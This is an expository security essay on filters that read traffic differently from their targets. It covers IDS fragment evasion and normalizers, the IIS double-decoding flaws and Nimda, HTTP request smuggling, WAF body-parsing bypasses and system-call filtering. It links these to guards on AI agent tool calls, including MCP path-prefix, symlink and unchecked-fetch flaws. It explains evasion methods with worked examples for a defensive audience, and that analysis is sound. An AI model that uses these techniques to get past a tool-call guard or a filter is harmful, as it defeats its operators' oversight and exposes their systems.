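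The two ends of a TCP connection can agree on a factor for interpreting how much data the recipient is ready to accept. They send this factor only at the start, so a restarted normalizer still can't tell which data the recipient will discard as too much. The normalizer could store the factor permanently, or it could remove the option to use one from every new connection, which would slow transfers over fast, long-distance links.

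In addition, a normalizer at the edge of the network protects the monitor only against incoming traffic. A machine inside can still send ambiguous packets out past the monitor, unless the site installs another normalizer on the inside or builds the monitor into the normalizer.

### Giving the monitor facts about each recipient

In 2003 Shankar and Paxson proposed active mapping, which avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the traffic. A mapping program sends test packets to each machine on the network and records how far away it is and how it handles cases such as overlapping fragments. When a packet is ambiguous, the monitor looks up the recipient's profile. Since the mapping happens in advance, it adds little work while the monitor is running.

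Handley and colleagues had already considered such a database in 2001. They doubted that a large site could build one, and pointed out that the monitor would also need a model of every variant of every system in it. Keeping the database up to date is another problem. In *Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, a message to an intrusion detection mailing list, Paxson (2007) identified outdated profiles as a significant difficulty with the method, which he had helped invent.

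Snort's developers took a related approach. Roesch (2004), in *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*, announced Frag3, a component that rejoins fragments the way the target would. It introduced the per-address rules that Snort still uses. These rules were based on operating system tests that had found seven ways of rejoining overlapping IPv4 fragments and six for TCP segments. After somebody published a way to evade Snort with fragments, mwatchinski (2006) of Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, replied in *Verified evasion in Snort* that such attacks were the reason for the rewrite. Frag3 could also account for a target's distance and how long the target waits for missing fragments.

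Operators may give up on assigning the rules. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) describes Snort's table of hosts as unmanageable on a large network, partly because a single public address can hide many machines. The study instead treated every recipient as a Windows machine. It also notes that the active mapping software once available for live traffic was no longer supported.

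Aubard and colleagues tested such default settings, which they consider the closest to real use. By default, Snort rejoins IP fragments according to its outdated Linux rule. In tests with up to three fragments, Snort reassembled IPv4 data differently from current Debian systems in as many as 66% of cases. Passive fingerprinting, which recognises an operating system from the packets it sends, could fill in the table automatically. Where several machines share an address, Aubard and colleagues suggest choosing the rule for each connection rather than for each address.

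Paxson's message mentions another possibility, in which the recipient works with the monitor in real time. The recipient reports how it read the data, so the monitor doesn't have to guess, but every recipient needs extra software.

### Forbidding the ambiguous message

The people who maintain a protocol can also change its rules. The standards document *Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (RFC 5722; Krishnan, 2009) changed those of IPv6 in response to an attack on firewalls that accept replies from outside but no new connections. Such a firewall distinguishes a reply from a request by the flags in the TCP header. An attacker sends a first fragment whose header has the flags of a reply, so the firewall passes it along with the rest of the packet. The next fragment overlaps the header and changes the flags. If the recipient keeps the newer data, the reassembled packet is a request for a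 new connection.

IPv4 firewalls already defended against this by dropping any fragment that started where it could overwrite those flags. In IPv6, other headers can come before the TCP header, so firewalls have no fixed point to check. Krishnan's document therefore forbids senders to create overlapping fragments. It also requires a recipient that finds an overlap to silently discard the whole packet, including any fragments that have yet to arrive.

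The requirement about later fragments proved impractical. Michal (2020), answering a question about the Linux kernel, explained that it would be too complicated to implement, would expose the machine to overload attacks and could destroy legitimate new fragments. A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) had already dropped the requirement.

More than a decade later, compliance is still poor. In *A New Model for Testing IPv6 Fragment Handling* (2023), Di Paolo, Bassetti and Spognardi sent reordered and duplicated fragments to versions of Linux, Windows and BSD, and none of these systems followed the standard. Aubard and colleagues found that Windows, Linux and FreeBSD still delivered data for six of the nine possible overlaps between two fragments. Only four of the 20 IPv6 implementations in their larger study complied fully. Those four ignored every test sequence, including the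 ones without overlaps, apparently because they can't rejoin IPv6 fragments at all.

The ban has still reduced the ambiguity. Every operating system family in the larger study except Solaris ignored about 80% of the IPv6 test sequences, which makes recipients behave more alike than they do with IPv4. But Snort and Suricata continue to reassemble IPv6 fragments as if they were IPv4 fragments, so they may read data that the recipient discarded.

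A similar ban would not work for TCP, where overlaps are a normal result of retransmission. A recipient often can't enforce a narrower ban on overlaps with conflicting content, because it has already passed the earlier data to a program and deleted its copy.

### Who has to change, and what stays ambiguous

| Approach | Who must change | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | The network's owner, who installs a device in the path | Traffic leaving the network, and data whose meaning depends on the receiving program |
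| Active mapping | The network's owner, who tests every machine, and the IDS developers | Machines that have changed since the last test, and behaviour that the tests didn't cover |
| Reassembly set per target | The IDS developers, who write the rules, and the operators, who assign them | Machines with a wrong or outdated rule, and machines that share an address |
| Changing the protocol | The developers of every operating system and every monitor | Systems that don't comply, and protocols without such a ban |

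Active mapping and per-target reassembly are attractive because they don't disrupt legitimate traffic, even when their information about a recipient is wrong. But an attack that exploits the error gets through too, and nobody notices. Both methods also have to predict complicated behaviour, such as how Linux treats three overlapping segments after merging two of them.

A normalizer doesn't have to make this prediction, because it decides the result itself. Its mistakes are also less dangerous to the monitor. Aubard and colleagues found one in OpenBSD's packet filter, pf, which rejoins IPv4 fragments. A 2018 change to protect pf from overload, since fixed, made the operating system treat some packets as complete before the last fragment had arrived, so it cut them short. On a gateway, such an error would damage the packet, but the monitor and the server behind the gateway would still receive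 the same bytes. Decoding a tool call once and giving the same copy to the guard and the executor has the same advantage.

The drawback is that every packet has to pass through a device that can break connections, so the choice depends on what a site can tolerate losing. Paxson wrote in 2007 that there was no consensus in favour of Snort's approach and that he leaned towards normalization. He also complained that vendors advertised resistance to evasion without enough detail for anyone to judge the claim. A diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks security threats, also calls rewriting traffic with pf the best option, though with caveats.

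## Encoded web addresses and file paths checked before they were decoded

A normalizer ensures that the monitor and the server receive the same packets, but the two can still interpret the text inside differently. A web address can encode the same file name in many ways, and a program has to decode it to find out which file is meant. In 2000 and 2001, researchers reported two flaws of this kind in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server. IIS contained both the filter and the recipient, but it decoded a requested path further after checking it, so it could open a file whose name it had never checked.

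### Percent-encoding and overlong UTF-8

Web addresses allow only a limited set of characters. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines percent-encoding, which represents any other byte as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, so a space becomes `%20`. Because the percent sign marks the start of a code, a literal percent sign becomes `%25`. Each letter can also be written either directly or as a code (A is `%41`), so an eight-letter word has at least 2⁸ = 256 spellings.

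UTF-8 is a common way of storing text as bytes. Every character has a number, which UTF-8 writes in one to four bytes. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, gives a bit pattern for each length, in which the positions marked x hold the number in binary. Numbers up to 127 take one byte, and numbers from 128 to 2,047 take two. The letter A has the number 65, which is 1000001 in binary. It fits into the one-byte pattern, but it also fits into the two-byte pattern with some padding:

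| Form | Pattern | The letter A |
|---|---|---|
| One byte (correct) | 0xxxxxxx | 01000001 |
| Two bytes (overlong) | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | 11000001 10000001 |

The two-byte form is called overlong because it pads the number with four unnecessary zeros. Encoders must not produce it, but a simple decoder that only collects the bits marked x gets 65 from either form and returns an A. A filter that searches for the one-byte form misses the overlong one.

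### The two flaws in IIS

A web server should hand out only the files in its web folders. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so a visitor could use them to reach the rest of the drive. Microsoft's web server, IIS, was designed to refuse such paths. But *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000), a note from the security coordination centre CERT/CC, reports that IIS accepted them when they contained certain Unicode characters. These were overlong forms of the slashes that separate folders. According to the security certification body GIAC, IIS checked the path before decoding these characters.

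Microsoft (2000) warned in bulletin MS00-078 that an attacker could reach any file on the same drive as the web folders, with the rights of the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors. By default, that account could run most operating system commands. Administrators were at much less risk if they had restricted the account, because the flaw did not override file permissions, or if they had moved the web folders to a separate drive. The patch made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid.

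*Security concerns with UTF-8* (Hart, 2000) reproduces an email from a public mailing list whose writer blames two mistakes: a path check at the wrong time and a poorly written UTF-8 decoder. Rejecting the malformed address corrected only the decoder mistake. Seven months later, in bulletin MS01-026, Microsoft (2001) had to repair a flaw that attackers could exploit without malformed characters. When a visitor asked to run a program on the server, IIS decoded the request, checked it, and then unnecessarily decoded it again.

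A harmless example shows why the order matters. Suppose a site forbids file names that contain spaces, and a visitor requests `Laguna%2520Beach.jpg`.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| First decoding turns `%25` into a percent sign | `Laguna%20Beach.jpg` |
| Check looks for a space | None found, so the request passes |
| Second decoding turns `%20` into a space | `Laguna Beach.jpg` |

The server opens a file that the check should have blocked. Decoding only once would have prevented this, because the server would have looked for a file whose name contains the literal characters `%20`, which the rule allows. So would checking after the second decoding, which would have found the space. Microsoft's patch moved the security checks after all the decoding.

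### The Nimda worm

In September 2001 the Nimda worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, exploited both flaws. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) describes how it spread through email, shared network folders and infected web pages, and by scanning the internet for vulnerable IIS servers. Microsoft had released a patch for the first flaw more than a year earlier and a patch for the second four months earlier.

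A revised advisory from CERT/CC (2001) lists 16 requests that an infected machine sends to a web server. Four look for a back door left by an earlier worm. The other twelve try to reach the same Windows command program, mostly by writing the path in different ways. CERT/CC considered formatting the system drive and reinstalling everything the only safe way to recover an infected machine. The advisory doesn't break infections down by route, so it doesn't show how much of the outbreak the decoding flaws caused.

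### Signatures that missed other spellings

The many spellings also caused trouble for IDS products because, as Symantec pointed out, no list of signatures could cover them all. Symantec's solution was to have the sensor process the address as a web server would, then search the result.

In July 2001 Roesch, Snort's author, wrote that Snort already converted web traffic to plain text so that its pattern matcher "cannot be evaded". Six weeks later, CERT/CC's *Multiple intrusion detection systems may be circumvented via %u encoding* (2001) reported that Snort and sensors from Cisco, Enterasys and Internet Security Systems missed requests written in another notation. IIS decoded this notation, but hardly any other product used it, so the sensors' developers had left it out. The vendors then added it to their decoders. A sensor doesn't need to support every notation if it treats unknown notation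 as suspicious. BlackICE, another product from Internet Security Systems, had caught the requests by raising an alarm about an invalid code.

Most vendors instead built their sensors to imitate particular servers, as they had done for overlapping fragments. Roelker, in *README.http_inspect*, describes a Snort component with enough settings to emulate any type of web server. Cisco's *Server-Level HTTP Normalization Encoding Options* includes a setting that decodes an address twice, as the flawed IIS did. This approach fails whenever a server accepts a spelling that the sensor's developers didn't anticipate. The same failure occurred in 2007 with full-width and half-width characters, which are variants of ordinary characters with their own numbers. According to CERT/CC's *HTTP content scanning systems full-width/half-width Unicode encoding bypass* (2007), various web content scanners failed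 to read them properly.

### Allowing only one spelling

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character numbers, removed one source of variety by forbidding programs to read overlong forms. Its standard had already forbidden programs to write them, but had allowed reading them because skipping the check made decoders simpler. The IIS flaw started a debate about this among the standard's maintainers.

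In the emails Hart collected, Mark Davis described a chain in which one program filters bytes, a second converts them to characters and a third acts on the characters. The filter is written as if each character had only one byte form. Davis saw three repairs: the last program could filter the characters itself, the filter could be changed to handle UTF-8, or the converter could reject overlong forms. He thought changing the converter would often be easiest. Ken Whistler objected that a strict rule would burden programs that have no reason to interpret the text, since even a routine that copies bytes might have to inspect every character to comply.

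The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) took effect in November, about three weeks after Microsoft's bulletin. It forbids programs from interpreting overlong forms as characters. It partly meets Whistler's objection by letting internal functions skip the check if another part of the program has already verified the data. Yergeau included the ban in RFC 3629, the internet standard for UTF-8, which requires decoders to protect against invalid sequences.

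The ban leaves only one valid way to encode each character as bytes, but the same text can still be written with different characters. For example, é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Both are valid and look the same to a reader. Yergeau warns that this can still cause errors in programs that compare names, and recommends converting text to a standard form first.

### Decoding fully before checking

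Percent-encoding can't have a similar ban, because addresses need codes for spaces and other special characters, so programs have to process addresses in the right order instead. Berners-Lee forbids decoding the same string more than once and requires a program to split an address into its parts before decoding them. If it decoded first, a file named `AC%2FDC`, where `%2F` is the code for a slash, would be read as a file DC in a folder AC. The safe order is to split the address, decode each part once, check the result and use exactly that result.

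A filter can't force later programs to follow this order. Microsoft's URLScan is a filter that runs inside IIS and blocks harmful requests (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003, *How To*). One of its settings guards against further decoding by decoding the address twice and rejecting the request if the second pass changes anything (Micro Focus, *Sample UrlScan.ini File*).

Decoding an address twice is enough to tell whether further decoding would change it. If D(x) is the result of decoding the text x, and D(D(x)) = D(x), then every later pass also gives D(x). An application that carelessly decodes the address again therefore gets the same text that the filter checked. URLScan would accept `Laguna%20Beach.jpg`, which stops changing after one pass, and reject `Laguna%2520Beach.jpg`, which changes again on the second.

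The guarantee holds only if the later program decodes by the same rules. Some programs turn a plus sign into a space, for example. *How IIS blocks characters in URLs*, a blog post by an IIS developer, says that IIS therefore rejects addresses with a plus sign in the path, even an encoded one, when it applies this test. The post also says that no standard forbids addresses that change when decoded twice, so the test causes some false positives. A file actually named `Laguna%20Beach.jpg` becomes unreachable because the filter rejects the only correct address for it. The test covers only the path and leaves the query (the part of an address after a question mark) to the application.

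Microsoft accepted these drawbacks and built the test into later versions of IIS, where it is on by default. STIG Viewer's *Double encoded URL requests must be prohibited by any IIS 10.0 website* (2026) shows that a security guide for IIS 10 still requires it. As a further safeguard, when IIS opens a file, it tells Windows to take the file name literally, without tidying it up first. If an irregular name has slipped past the earlier checks, Windows can't find the file and the request fails.

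### File paths in MCP servers

An agent's file tool receives a path as a JSON argument in a tool call. After a program decodes any JSON escapes, the operating system still has to work out which file the path leads to. This second step caused trouble in the filesystem server, one of the MCP project's reference implementations, which is supposed to limit an agent to permitted folders. In July 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two ways past the limit.

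GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a flaw in how the server compared folder names. The server only tested whether the requested path started with the text of a permitted path, as Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability* explains. If an operator permits a folder called `notes`, a neighbouring folder called `notes-old` also passes. More decoding would not have helped, because the path was already fully decoded. The check has to compare complete folder names.

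The other flaw, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), involved symbolic links. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, so a path that begins in a permitted folder can end outside it. The server tried to look up where a link led, but according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109*, it mishandled errors during the lookup, which let an attacker bypass the check completely.

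Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws. The remedy for links is similar to the one for encoded addresses. The server should first find the real location, then compare it with the permitted folders, and refuse the request if it can't find the location. This works as long as nobody changes the file or link after the server checks it and before the server uses it.

### Network addresses in MCP servers

Web addresses present a similar problem when an agent's tool fetches them. The domain name system (DNS) translates the name in an address into a numeric IP address, and the server at that IP address can redirect the request elsewhere. Checking only the name therefore doesn't establish which machine will receive the request.

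Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five operators had repaired MCP servers that sent requests without checking where an address led. Anyone who could influence an agent using these servers might have reached the organisation's internal systems. The operators were Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

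Unlike IIS, which made its check too early, some of these servers made no check at all. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the software from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Google's database server is a closer match, because it didn't restrict redirects or check the IP address it was about to contact. Google made the server check that numeric address against lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges. It also added a guard against DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a domain name points the name to a different IP address after the check.

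Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported all five cases, had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently. The five repairs support that prediction, but they don't show how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it and Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers he found to be safe. By his account, five US federal government MCP servers still had unresolved findings in October.

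## HTTP requests that a firewall and a server read differently

The IIS flaws concerned a single address within a request. Two programs can also read the same request as ending in different places, and a filter can then miss an entire request. The attack that exploits this, called HTTP request smuggling, has been public since 2005, and researchers were still finding new versions twenty years later.

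On large websites, a front-end, such as a load balancer, a cache or a web application firewall (WAF), takes requests from visitors and forwards them to a back-end, which runs the site. To save time, the front-end often sends many visitors' requests over one shared connection. HTTP/1.1, a 1990s version of the web's protocol that is still common between servers, places these requests one after another with nothing in between, so each program has to work out from the headers where one request ends and the next starts. A tool call to a remote MCP server is also an HTTP request, so it can pass through a front-end and a back-end in the same way.

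### Two ways to state a message's length

The body of a request is the content after the headers, such as the data from a form. HTTP/1.1 has two headers that state its length:

- `Content-Length` gives the number of bytes in the body.
- `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` announces a body made of chunks. Each chunk begins with its own size, and a chunk of size zero ends the body. Senders use this when they don't know the total size in advance.

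A request with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header can have two different ends, depending on which header the recipient follows. In *HTTP/1.1* (RFC 9112), the current standard, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke explain why the protocol didn't forbid the combination. Some early programs sent chunks along with an estimate of the total size, which the recipient could use for a progress bar. The standard therefore gave the chunks precedence over the byte count.

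Suppose the front-end uses the byte count to find where a request ends, and the back-end uses the chunks. An attacker sends a request whose byte count covers extra text after the last chunk.

| Data on the shared connection, in order | Front-end, using the byte count | Back-end, using the chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Headers of the attacker's request | Attacker's request begins | Attacker's request begins |
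| Chunk of size zero | Attacker's request continues | Attacker's request ends |
| Extra text | Attacker's request ends | A second request begins |
| Next visitor's request | Visitor's request | The second request continues |

A filter in the front-end treats the extra text as form data, while the back-end processes it as a request. The back-end also appends the next visitor's request to the attacker's text, so the attack can harm other people as well as get past the filter. The attack also works when the front-end uses the chunks and the back-end uses the byte count.

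### From the 2005 paper to the attacks on PayPal

*HTTP Request Smuggling*, a 2005 paper by Linhart, Klein and colleagues for the security company Watchfire, described the attack. Segal (2005) announced the paper on a security mailing list in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* and called the ability to bypass a WAF the attack's most serious consequence. For example, a smuggled request could carry the Nimda worm past a WAF that would otherwise have stopped it.

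Vendors responded with patches. In *whitepaper on HTTP request smuggling*, Nordstrom (2005), a developer of the proxy server Squid, considered the problem manageable and thought Squid itself was now safe. According to *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* (Klein, 2020), researchers then did little work on request smuggling for about a decade.

Kettle revived the subject in 2019 with *HTTP Desync Attacks*. He works for PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites. He thought others had avoided the attack because it seemed difficult and because a test on a live site could corrupt a real visitor's request. He devised a test that makes a vulnerable back-end wait for data the front-end never forwards. The delay shows that the two read the request differently, with almost no risk to other visitors.

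By then many servers rejected requests with two `Content-Length` headers, so the simplest form of the attack rarely worked. Few rejected a request with both `Content-Length` and `Transfer-Encoding`, because the standard at the time told them to ignore `Content-Length` in that case, which implied that the request was acceptable. Kettle wrote the `Transfer-Encoding` header in slightly irregular ways, so that one server recognised it and the other used `Content-Length` instead. The irregular header is harmless if both servers handle it the same way.

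On the project management site Trello, Kettle smuggled a request to edit his own profile. The back-end added the next visitor's request to the profile text, including their login cookies. At New Relic, a software company, the internal systems relied on the front-end to check who sent each request, so a smuggled request gave him administrator access.

PayPal had to fix the problem twice. Kettle replaced a script on its login page and could have collected the passwords of everybody who logged in with Safari or Internet Explorer. PayPal then had Akamai, the company that ran its front-end servers, reject every request with a chunked body. A few weeks later Kettle split the Transfer-Encoding header over two lines. Akamai's servers didn't recognise it and let the request through, so he controlled the login page again. PayPal paid him 18,900 dollars for the first report and 20,000 for the second.

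Akamai also changed its servers to give chunks precedence, about 48 hours after Kettle's presentation. But a month later, Kettle's follow-up to *HTTP Desync Attacks* presented new variants that worked on other systems. In 2022, his *Browser-Powered Desync Attacks* extended the attack to sites with a single server by using the victim's own browser to send the ambiguous request.

### What the standard requires

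The 2022 standard has stricter rules about length than its predecessors:

- A sender must not put both headers in one message.
- A server that receives both may reject the request or use the chunks. In either case it must close the connection after responding, so that leftover text can't run into another request.
- A front-end that forwards such a request must first remove `Content-Length`.
- If a request has no `Transfer-Encoding` and its byte count is invalid, the server must reject it and close the connection. The one exception is a list that repeats the same valid number.

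Fielding and colleagues also write that a message with both headers "ought to be handled as an error". Internet standards define how binding "must" and "should" are, but not "ought". Nottingham (2021), one of the standard's editors, asked server developers in July of that year whether to strengthen the wording. Researchers had found an arrangement of servers that seemed vulnerable to smuggling even if everyone followed the rules closely, and a number of servers didn't reject requests with both headers. The published text still has "ought".

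A program can apply these rules only to headers it recognises. If the front-end doesn't recognise a malformed `Transfer-Encoding` header, it treats the request as an ordinary one with a byte count and never applies the rule about conflicting headers.

The standard also leaves some choices to developers. Each header line should end with two control characters, but a recipient may accept the second one alone. Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*, found a server that didn't. The server was safe by itself, but an attacker could have exploited it behind a front-end that accepted the second character alone, even though the standard permits both behaviours. Fielding and colleagues warn of this danger where they allow servers to be lenient about spaces in a request's first line.

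In March 2026, Schwartz's *Security Considerations for Optimistic Protocol Transitions in HTTP/1.1* added another rule, for a case that needs no malformed header. A client can ask a proxy to turn the connection into a tunnel for other data. Some clients save time by sending that data before the proxy answers. If the proxy refuses the tunnel, it interprets the data as further HTTP requests. An untrusted program that uses the tunnel can exploit this to make requests in the client's name. Proxies must now close the connection whenever they refuse a tunnel, which slows down some clients that had behaved correctly.

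### The argument for retiring HTTP/1.1 between servers

In August 2025 Kettle argued that patching had failed and that servers should stop using HTTP/1.1 to communicate with each other. He and several other researchers had just earned more than $350,000 in rewards for reporting new attacks. One flaw inside the network of Cloudflare, another company that runs front-end servers, had exposed over 24 million websites, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. A flaw at Akamai led to 74 rewards from affected companies and took 65 days to repair fully after Kettle contacted Akamai.

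Many of the new attacks used `Expect`, an old header that lets a client send a request's headers first and wait for permission to send the body. The front-end then has to keep track of whether a body is still coming. On some sites it failed to do this even when the `Expect` header was valid. On a GitLab server that stored attachments to security reports, an irregular `Expect` header let the researchers receive a response meant for somebody else. After 27,000 requests, they got a video from another person's report.

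Kettle accepts that each of these attacks exploits a programming mistake, but argues that HTTP/1.1 makes small mistakes dangerous. Visitors' requests stay separate only if both servers calculate the same length for each one. HTTP/2, the next version, is a binary format that gives the length of each message unambiguously and labels each request with a number. HTTP/2 software has bugs too, but Kettle expects far fewer of them to let one request run into another.

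Jeffries (2025), in *What about http 1 must die?*, a reply on Squid's mailing list, objected that Kettle had mostly listed flaws that might occur if a program were badly designed, and that following the standard prevents several of them. He is right about some cases. The standard requires a server to reject a header split over two lines or join the lines before interpreting it. If Akamai's servers had done so, Kettle's second attack on PayPal would probably have failed. But the attacks worked on live sites run by large, experienced companies. A protocol that is safe only when every program in the chain follows every rule is a poor basis for a filter, because the filter's owner often doesn't control the other programs.

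### Request bodies that a WAF misreads

A WAF and an application can interpret the contents of a request differently even when both identify the same end point for it. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested this for three body formats: JSON, XML (another text format for structured data) and multipart, which browsers use to upload files. Multipart separates the parts of the body with a string that the sender chooses and declares in a header.

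Akhavani and colleagues tested five WAFs with their default settings: AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare's WAF and the open-source ModSecurity. The WAFs sat in front of small applications built with seven popular web frameworks. The researchers used a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs. It started from valid requests containing a simple attack that all the WAFs normally blocked, and altered only the parts around the attack, such as separators, field names and headers.

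In one example, a request declares its multipart separator twice, once normally and once in pieces. An old standard allows a separator to be split this way. The firewall uses the first separator and finds a harmless field. The framework joins the pieces and uses the result, so it reads the attack that the firewall missed.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests. A request counted as a bypass only if the WAF let it through and the framework then extracted the intact attack from it. The second condition matters because most WAFs let through requests they can't parse. Without it, more than half of the altered requests would have counted as bypasses, including many that no application could read.

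After removing alterations that made no difference, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 bypasses, which they sorted into 24 classes.

| Body format | Bypasses | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |

The number of classes better measures how many separate weaknesses there were, because the larger figure counts bypasses for each pairing of a WAF with a framework. Inserting two different stray characters at the same place can also count as two bypasses. All seven frameworks accepted at least one bypass. Four of the five WAFs let some through. The exception was AWS WAF, although the paper's abstract lists it with the others.

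An attacker can often choose the format as well. Akhavani and colleagues looked at the "forgot password" pages of 100 popular sites and excluded about half, for reasons such as not being in English. Only two of the remaining sites used multipart, but more than 90% accepted ordinary form requests that the researchers had converted to multipart. The sample is small and covers only one kind of page, but it suggests that a WAF needs to parse formats that the site itself never uses.

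The vendors acknowledged the findings. Microsoft was already replacing the tested rules with a newer set that fixes these flaws, so the results apply to the WAFs as they were configured in 2024.

### How well the normalizing proxy worked

Akhavani and colleagues also built HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that sits in front of the WAF and normalizes request bodies, much as the 2001 normalizer did with packets. They generated its parser from the formal grammar in the multipart standards. The parser stores each body in a data structure that cannot represent obsolete or optional features. The proxy then writes a new body from that structure, so the WAF and the application never receive the attacker's original. The proxy rejects any request that doesn't fit the grammar.

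In a test on 63 of the multipart bypasses, chosen from all 12 classes, the proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. The proxy also accepted a set of valid bodies taken from the test suites of three other programs.

This is good evidence that strict parsing stops the known multipart tricks, but the abstract claims that the proxy stops every bypass in the paper. The proxy doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses. The researchers also didn't run their fuzzer against the proxy. They argued that the WAF would block any request that got past the proxy, since it wasn't among the bypasses they had found, but this assumes that the first round of fuzzing found them all. They didn't measure the proxy's speed or its false positives on real traffic. Because it rejected most of the test requests instead of rewriting them, whether a busy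 site could use it would depend largely on the false-positive rate.

### Should programs tolerate faulty input?

Many of these disagreements exist because developers followed the advice of Jon Postel, who edited the early internet standards. In 1980 he recommended that programs be strict about what they send and tolerant of what they receive, advice usually quoted as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept".

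In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against broadly applying Postel's advice to tolerate imperfect messages, but they explain why it made sense. Postel introduced it by remarking that people might interpret his specification differently. No specification is perfect, and a protocol in use is worth far more than a perfect document. If early programs had refused every slightly odd message, the internet might have grown more slowly. Tolerance also helps where people write the input by hand, as with web pages, or where nobody can update the software at the other end.

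Thomson and Schinazi object mainly that tolerance makes errors permanent. If existing programs accept a faulty message, the developer who caused the fault may never notice it. Other developers then have to accept it too, or their programs won't work with the one that sends it. They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers cut the connection if a client's first message ended with an empty optional field. Client developers had to order the fields to avoid this, although the standard allowed any order.

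Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programs stop with a clear error, so that developers find their mistakes early, and that a protocol's maintainers keep revising it. Strictness works only if enough programs are strict that a new one will run into them. It can also be impractical. The protocol that internet providers use to exchange routes once required them to drop the whole session after a single invalid message, and many didn't comply. A later standard replaced this rule with milder responses to specific errors, which gave everyone the same instructions for handling faulty messages.

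The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some people doubted that the advice applies everywhere. But the case against tolerance is stronger for filters than in Thomson and Schinazi's general argument, which mainly concerns whether two programs can communicate. Two tolerant programs may communicate perfectly well while a filter between them misreads what they exchange.

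Sergey Bratus, who co-wrote *WAFFLED*, also helped found language-theoretic security, a school of thought that is even stricter about input. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language defined by a grammar, and calls for one parser to check the whole input against that grammar before any other code uses it. Many programs instead alternate between checking input and acting on it, so they may act on part of a message before finding that the rest is invalid.

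The grammar should also be simple. For some simple classes of grammar, a procedure can always determine whether two grammars describe the same set of inputs. No such procedure can exist for context-free grammars in general, a larger class that allows many kinds of nested structure. A complicated format may therefore make it impossible to prove that a filter and a recipient accept the same messages.

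The two programs must agree on what a message means as well as on whether to accept it. In a typical smuggling attack, both servers accept the request and disagree only about its length. HTTP-Normalizer deals with this by forwarding a newly written message instead of the one it checked. But a grammar, like a tool's schema, can't identify a harmful request that is well formed.

Thomson and Schinazi think tolerating faulty messages does the most damage early in a protocol's life, because later programs copy what the first ones accept. MCP requires servers to reject a tool call whose header and body name different tools, and this rule is therefore easier to introduce now than it would be after servers had accepted mismatched calls for years.

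### Which fixes lasted

Patches for particular tricks lasted the shortest time. PayPal's first patch failed within weeks because it blocked a header that an attacker could write in another way. Patches have made the old attacks much harder, but Kettle warns that some of this progress is an illusion. Many WAFs now detect and block the standard test for smuggling, so a site can pass the test even though its servers still interpret requests differently.

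Rejecting ambiguous messages has a better record. The attack with two `Content-Length` headers had mostly stopped working by 2019 because servers refused such requests, and HTTP-Normalizer stopped most of its test cases in the same way. The obstacle is compatibility. Amazon's load balancer, for example, forwards some malformed headers that it doesn't recognise but Microsoft's IIS does. Amazon told Kettle that it knew about this but wouldn't change the default, because some very old client programs send malformed requests. Customers can switch on stricter handling.

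In 2019 Kettle preferred that front-ends normalize ambiguous requests rather than reject them, because rejection disrupts more legitimate traffic, and he said Cloudflare seemed to do this well. Cloudflare's 2025 flaw arose further along the chain. Its systems apparently converted some HTTP/2 requests to HTTP/1.1 for internal use and then back again, and rewriting a normalized request in this way can make it ambiguous again.

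HTTP/2 is probably the most durable fix for disagreements about length, if it runs all the way to the back-end. Many front-ends accept HTTP/2 from browsers but convert it to HTTP/1.1 for the back-end. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the conversion adds another statement of the length that can conflict with the others. The connection between the browser and the front-end matters less, since visitors rarely share it. In August 2025, several major products, including nginx, Akamai and Amazon's CloudFront, could not yet send HTTP/2 to a back-end.

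HTTP/2 does not prevent the disagreements described in *WAFFLED*, because an HTTP/2 request can contain the same multipart, JSON or XML body. To prevent them, the application has to use the WAF's parsed copy of the body, or the WAF has to reject every body that the application might interpret differently.

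## System-call filters and the gap between check and use

A filter and a recipient can interpret a request the same way and still act on different things, because what the request refers to can change after the check. This gap between check and use was a problem for system-call filters, which checked the sensitive requests a program made to its operating system. Of the older security tools, these filters are the most similar to a tool-call guard.

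The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's files, network connections and hardware. Other programs can work freely in their own memory, but for almost anything else they have to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Like a tool call, a system call names a function and supplies arguments, and a program with more access carries it out.

MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) use the Netscape browser to explain the appeal of filtering system calls. Netscape opened some documents in a separate viewer, and a malicious document could make the viewer read and change the user's other files. A filter on the viewer's system calls could limit the damage without anyone having to rewrite the viewer.

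### How Janus intercepted a request

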